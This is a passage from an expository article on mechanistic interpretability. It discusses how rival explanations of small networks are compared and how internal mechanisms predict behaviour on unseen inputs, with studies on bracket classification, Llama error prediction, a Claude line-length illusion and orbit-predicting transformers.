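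So a circuit's score for a candidate *z*, given inputs *x* and *y*, depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *x*. When *z* is the right answer, this combination leaves every card where it was, whatever the inputs are. One calculation can therefore cover many pairs of inputs.

Wu and colleagues used this to compare the explanations. They wrote programs that take a network's parameters and an explanation of it, and return an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. A program could always return 0 per cent, which is a valid guarantee for any network but gives no information. It could also run the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, which gives the exact accuracy without any explanation. A good explanation should allow a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time than checking every pair.

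The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the other scores. It then calculates how much the real network could differ from the idealised one. If the right answer leads by at least 3 in the idealised network, and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must also be right. If the difference could reduce the lead by 4, the program can't guarantee that the real network is right.

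For S₅, Wu and colleagues used the new explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy three times as fast as by trying every pair. The guaranteed minimum was at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the trained networks. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

This is a stricter test than fitting the parameters, because any part of the network that the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee. But it measures completeness more than truth. A correct description of each neuron may still omit a fact that the proof needs, such as that the same numbers recur across neurons. Wu and colleagues wrote the programs for the rival explanations as well as their own, and someone else might have obtained better guarantees from the rivals. More than half of the networks did not reach the 95 per cent guarantee even with the new explanation. A good guarantee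 also doesn't rule out other explanations, since a different one might support an equally good guarantee.

### Too many descriptions and too many causes

The dispute over S₅ was mainly about how to describe the same neurons. A different problem arises when a network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the first problem *underspecification* and the second *overdetermination*, and recommends a different remedy for each.

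Underspecification means that many descriptions fit the same data. For example, Joshi and colleagues describe a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts and, under certain assumptions, provably recovers whatever varies between the two texts in a pair. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it will recover a mixture of them, and the data contain no evidence that they are separate. *Dead Salmons* recommends narrowing the set of acceptable explanations, for example by limiting the size of a probe or preferring circuits with fewer parts.

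Overdetermination means that more than one cause is sufficient on its own, like the two paths A and B that could each detect a repeated name. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between them, because a circuit with only A is the same size as one with only B. If swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no rule that treats them alike can favor one over the other.

Further interventions can single out one circuit. If the researcher sets A to 1 when no name repeats, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. *Dead Salmons* advises researchers who haven't run these tests to report that either path suffices, rather than publish one of them as the circuit. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would reveal the second path, particularly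 if it is active only in some contexts.

In practice the remedies overlap. A swap distinguished the two readings of the XOR network given at the start, although these were rival descriptions rather than rival causes. Further interventions also have an advantage over narrower criteria, because they can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly and never eliminate one that is exactly right. A rule such as "linear maps only" may exclude the right explanation in advance.

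The S₅ networks may have both problems. According to Wu and colleagues, each network adds up the scores of several circuits, and for some representations one circuit alone is enough to give the right answer the highest score. In a network with two such circuits, the answer would be overdetermined.

### Realism, pragmatism and explanatory virtues

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi take the realist view that a trained network contains an explanation researchers can find. Jaburi also worked on the proof-based comparison. The S₅ case fits realism well. Two groups seemed to have found different algorithms, but closer study revealed a structure that accounts for what both had observed. This would be surprising if the algorithms were only ways of talking about the network. But the evidence may still fit more than one explanation. *Dead Salmons*, which doesn't reject realism, points out that realists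 especially need identifiability, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm while the evidence fits several.

Joshi and colleagues ask only for what all the remaining explanations have in common. They think evidence can identify this without showing which explanation is true. How much it can identify depends on what researchers can do to the network. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In the S₅ example, we could replace the neuron's numbers 2k − 6 and 6 − 2m with 2k and −2m. The total would be the same for every pair of shuffles, so no test of the network's answers could tell the two versions apart. This hardly matters, because the neuron compares *k* with *m* in both versions.

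Pragmatists accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and guides interventions. Physicists likewise accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention as theories that posit different entities but make the same predictions. *Dead Salmons* defends a demanding form of pragmatism, in which researchers must say which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will accept, and how they will count errors. Once they have made these choices, it is a matter of fact which explanation does best.

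In the S₅ case, how useful each account is depends heavily on the question. To predict what a perfectly trained network will answer, we need only know that it combines shuffles correctly, and none of the three accounts improves on that. To predict which inputs will be affected when we remove a particular neuron, we need the comparison of *k* with *m*. Only the account by Wu and colleagues has provided a guarantee without trying every input. A pragmatist can therefore keep all three accounts, but has to say what each is for. A pragmatist who cared only about predicting answers would have had no reason to look for the structure that reconciled the three accounts.

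In the dispute about misleading directions, too, the aim matters. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of the method replied to Makelov and colleagues partly by pointing out that its explanations still allow prediction and control. That is a good reply if the aim is to change the model's output, but it is not enough for finding out why the model made a mistake when nobody was intervening.

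Researchers can also choose among the explanations that fit the evidence by comparing virtues such as simplicity and unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed such criteria for mechanistic interpretability, so the approach is compatible with realism. *Dead Salmons* accepts these preferences as a way to rule out some explanations but notes that they may leave ties, as with A and B. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

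For S₅, unification favours the account by Wu and colleagues, since it explains why the other two fit as well as they do. Simplicity alone could favour "the network multiplies matrices", which is short but gives no useful guarantee of the network's accuracy. Proof-based comparison avoids this problem because a simple explanation scores better only if it makes the guarantee faster to compute or closer to the true accuracy. But this method requires an exact definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for shuffles but not for whether a film review is negative.

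## Predicting behaviour on inputs the researcher has not examined

Two explanations that fit everything a network has done so far may still imply different outputs for a new input. Suppose a classifier has correctly rated a thousand reviews containing "not". "It applies negation to the next word" and "it counts negative words" might both fit all thousand ratings, but they imply opposite ratings for "not bad at all". A redescription of the thousand ratings implies nothing about that phrase. Researchers can therefore check whether an explanation has any content by writing down what it implies for new inputs before they run the model on them.

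Barez and colleagues recommend testing explanations with people. Some participants see an explanation and others don't, and both groups predict what the model will do on inputs held back from the study. The comparison is necessary because people can often guess what a model will do from its purpose. But if the held-back inputs resemble those already examined, a wrong explanation may predict the model's behaviour as well as the right one. The test is most informative on out-of-distribution inputs, particularly those on which rival explanations disagree.

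### Brackets that two rules classify differently

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately created such a disagreement in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could learn either rule and classify every training string correctly.

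| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `()))` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |

In the last string, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets goes 1, 0, −1, 0. The string has equal numbers of each, but the third bracket has no open bracket to close.

All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings of the third kind, 66 networks answered "true" every time, as the counting rule implies. Only three answered "false" every time, although 28 gave that answer for at least 90 per cent of the strings.

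On unfamiliar strings, eighteen single-layer networks followed a rule that nobody had planned. They answered "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" if it began with a closing one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those that should be "false". Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to override it only on familiar inputs. Even a perfect summary of the networks' behaviour on familiar strings would have left this rule out.

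The researchers used only a network's attention weights on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. The networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the relevant weights are those from the marker to each bracket. A bracket counts as a *violation* if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at that point, as they do at the third and fourth brackets of `()))`. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more weight than every non-violation, or gives every violation less. For `()))`, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would qualify. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it tracks violations on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and non-violations.

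No single-layer network had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head answered "false" to most of the new strings. But only 68 per cent of the networks that answered this way had one, so the presence of a hierarchical head predicts behaviour better than its absence does.

Li and colleagues also compared the heads with two other predictors of a network's rule. One used general statistics of the attention weights that don't refer to nesting, such as the largest weight and its average position. The other used only the training settings, namely the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small). Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

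| Predictor | Networks held out at random | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen networks with the same settings, the settings predicted behaviour best, so looking inside the network was unnecessary. Internal evidence was better only when the settings were new. Even then, the general statistics predicted behaviour slightly better than the heads did, so good predictions didn't require the idea of a violation. But predicting from the statistics required a classifier trained on networks whose rule was already known, whereas anyone who thinks about nesting could have guessed what a hierarchical head would mean.

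### Heads that work against the rule they predict

The obvious explanation for these predictions is that the heads find violations and the network uses them to apply the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but behaviour on the new strings often changed a lot, and the direction of the change depended on the type of head.

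*Violation-detecting heads* always give violations more weight. As expected, networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change. *Sign-matching heads* favour violations if the string's last bracket is a violation, and favour the other brackets if it isn't. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the change, so the heads had been suppressing the rule, even though networks that had them were more likely to follow it. Flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

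This could happen because the new strings all contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last bracket is never a violation. In `())(`, a sign-matching head therefore puts its weight on the three brackets that aren't violations, which may lead later parts of the network to classify the string as properly nested. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Either possibility would explain why a head could be a sign of the rule without helping to carry it out.

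However, the reversal appears only when the researchers sort heads by what they do on the *new* strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by what they did on familiar strings, which is the information used for the predictions, flattening either type tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less. The heads sorted by new strings also predict the rule, since 94 per cent of the networks that have them follow it, so a head can predict the rule without causing networks to follow it. But most of the heads one would use to make a forecast seem to support the rule they predict.

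### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network could get every training sentence right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two were always the same word. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

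This time the researchers looked in the first three layers for a head that, just before the question begins, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 networks, and about 76 per cent of these mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences. The published figures imply that only about 8 of the other 20 networks (40 per cent) did so. Checking for such a head therefore helps predict how a network will treat new sentences, but the prediction is often wrong.

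The head's name is also doubtful. Li and colleagues call it a "main auxiliary-detecting" head, but on familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one too, so a head that detected the first auxiliary would have passed the same test. Flattening these heads, or replacing their attention patterns with average ones, changed the networks' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so in this experiment the heads did not measurably support or suppress the rule. Li and colleagues accordingly describe the reversal they found with brackets as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

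In the 2019 dispute over attention, researchers treated weights as poor explanations if changing them did not affect the output. These heads would have been poor explanations by that test, yet they carried information about how a network would handle inputs it had never seen. Li and colleagues, who are instrumentalists, think this is reason enough to include the heads in a theory of the network.

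Knowing the cause is also useful for two practical reasons. First, strengthening the sign-matching heads to get more nesting would probably reduce it. Second, a sign is only as reliable as the circumstances that connect it with the behaviour. Li and colleagues could measure this connection because they had hundreds of networks trained in much the same way, with known behaviour. A company predicting how its one large model will behave has no such population, so it needs another reason to trust the sign.

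### Causes as predictors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that causes usually make better predictors. They studied the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks for which earlier work had found at least part of the mechanism. They changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding typos or using names from another language, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong.

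The main method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses interchange interventions. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the researchers first use familiar sentences to find the directions that encode the repeated name's position. They then copy a new sentence's activations along these directions into runs on several familiar sentences that the model had completed correctly. The score is the share of these runs in which the model gives the name the swap should produce. If it does so in 18 of 20 runs, the score is 0.9, and the model has probably computed the repeated name's position in the new sentence. If it does so in only 8, it probably hasn't, and its answer to the new sentence is likely to be wrong.

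Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives its own answer, and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones for four of the ten kinds of change. Guessing would score 0.5. For confidence, the table gives the best of four versions.

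| Change to the input | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe on last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Another currency in questions about prices | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice questions | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Simulation did best on eight of the ten. The price questions, which ask whether an item's cost falls between two limits, show why testing on familiar inputs can mislead. On familiar inputs, the probe scored 0.955 and simulation 0.907, so a researcher would have preferred the probe. With an unfamiliar currency, the probe dropped to 0.627 and simulation to 0.856. Many activation patterns correlate with correct answers in one kind of text, but few still do when the text changes, and those few were mostly the ones the model used to produce its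 answers.

However, the advantage also depended on how the researchers read the results. The score was 0.856 when they checked whether each run gave the expected answer, but 0.624, no better than confidence, when they used the probabilities of the first few output tokens. Reading the causal directions with an ordinary probe did not always help either. When the researchers reworded the sentences about two names, that probe scored 0.665, while a probe trained on the remaining activations, which supposedly play no part in the task, scored 0.749.

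The study also found that some activations in early layers had strong and specific effects on the answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be right. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these variables easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. If a model always finds the repeated name but sometimes copies the wrong name to the output, the position of the repeated name affects the answer but does not help predict the errors.

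These results don't contradict the bracket experiment, because the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues compared networks and made their predictions without looking at the new inputs. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to one model, and had to run the model on each new input before they could say whether its answer was likely to be right. Their method also requires a known mechanism. The multiple-choice questions range from law to algebra and share little except their format, so the researchers had only a very incomplete account of how the model answers them. On familiar questions of this kind, simulation scored slightly below confidence (0.785 against 0.810).

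### An input designed to fool Claude

A researcher can also use a mechanism to find an input on which the model ought to fail. The best example comes from Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. In fixed-width text, the model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, although its input is tokens without column numbers. In one prompt, the limit is about 50 characters and the unfinished line has 42. A space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum".

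Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found features that are active over ranges of character counts, for example from 35 to 55 and from 45 to 65. Together these features trace a curve that the activations follow as the line gets longer. Certain attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines to get the number of characters left, and later layers compare this with the length of the planned next word. The curve lies almost entirely within six dimensions. When the researchers replaced the activations in these dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's prediction about the line break changed. Deleting the dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

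Some heads measure earlier lines by attending from one line break to the previous one. The researchers found that in other kinds of text these heads sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. In files that list changes to computer code, this string marks the start of a section, so it makes sense to count from there, but it has no meaning in ordinary prose. If the account was right, inserting "@@" into the passage about aluminium should make the heads count from the wrong place, even if the length of the line stayed the same.

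It did. The heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted line breaks properly. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was longer. They compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter.

An inserted "@@" is so unusual that it might have disrupted the model's prediction for some unrelated reason. As a control, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Most pairs reduced the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs had a large effect, and most of these were also symbols used in code or to separate text. The more a pair drew the heads' attention away, the more it tended to disrupt the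 prediction.

This is a much stronger test than one a redescription could pass. "Claude keeps track of line length" gives no reason to try "@@" rather than "##" or "qq". But code symbols might also have another effect, such as making the model treat the passage as code, where lines follow other conventions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by restoring the heads' original attention weights while leaving "@@" in the text. If the line break came back, the change in attention would be what had removed it.

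### Good forecasts of orbits without the physics

A network's accurate predictions are also weak evidence that it represents the process that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, which means it accounted for almost all the variation. This accuracy is only weak evidence that the network represents gravity.

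If it does, it should be easy to teach it about forces. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to

m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the correct forces and had it predict the rest. They then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. So the task was possible for something that started from the right quantities.

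A related test used Othello, in which different orders of the same moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board a random label, trained networks on 100 labelled games and checked whether games with the same final board received the same prediction. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect consistency, a transformer already trained to predict moves scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. The networks already trained to predict moves tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

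These results narrow the earlier finding that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to predict moves, but don't overturn it. They concern whether the board also guides what a network learns next, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs, the one that had already learned to predict moves reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one that started untrained.

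The failure on orbits may also have been due more to the network's design than to learning from sequences. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represented space this poorly would have trouble calculating distances and the forces that depend on them.

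Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When it received only the most recent positions, it developed representations of force, because Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two.

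Both networks can predict undisturbed orbits, but an orbit that changes partway through could show which method a network uses. If something knocked the planet off course, a network that calculates forces should need only a couple of new positions to recover, while the old positions would mislead a network that fits an ellipse to the whole history. A researcher who knew which quantities a network computes could predict its response before running the test.

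### Tests on large language models in 2026

Several papers call for more tests of this kind. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that researchers should use them to anticipate which inputs will cause problems. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that a circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. If GPT-2 wrongly answers "John" and the proposed circuit answers "Mary", the circuit may do the task correctly but leave out whatever made the model choose "John". Testing the circuit only on sentences the model gets right would not reveal this omission.

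Few researchers have run such tests on large language models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites only three studies with a similar aim, including the work on brackets and the work on Llama. It proposes a competition in which participants receive a difficult mathematics problem and a model that has solved it, and predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes.

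The organisers write each solution as a short program, so that they can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. For example, a geometry problem about a triangle becomes a template with three adjustable side lengths. A model counts as fragile on a problem if it fails on most of the variants. Half of the 180 problems were previously unpublished, and the 30 used for the final test stay private so that participants cannot adjust an explanation to fit results they have already seen. The organisers use models that people rely on for hard problems.

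The first results are modest. On a sample of problems given to an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a probe on the model's activations predicted fragility with 58 per cent accuracy, against 50 for guessing. A method based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69 per cent. The spread across repeated tests was about 8 and 10 points respectively. Neither method describes how the model solves a problem, and participants may also use the model's answers and written reasoning, so an entry could win without explaining anything. To credit an explanation for a winning entry's accuracy, the organisers would have to compare the entry with the best one that uses only those answers and written reasoning, and then check whether altering the mechanism it describes makes a sound solution fragile.
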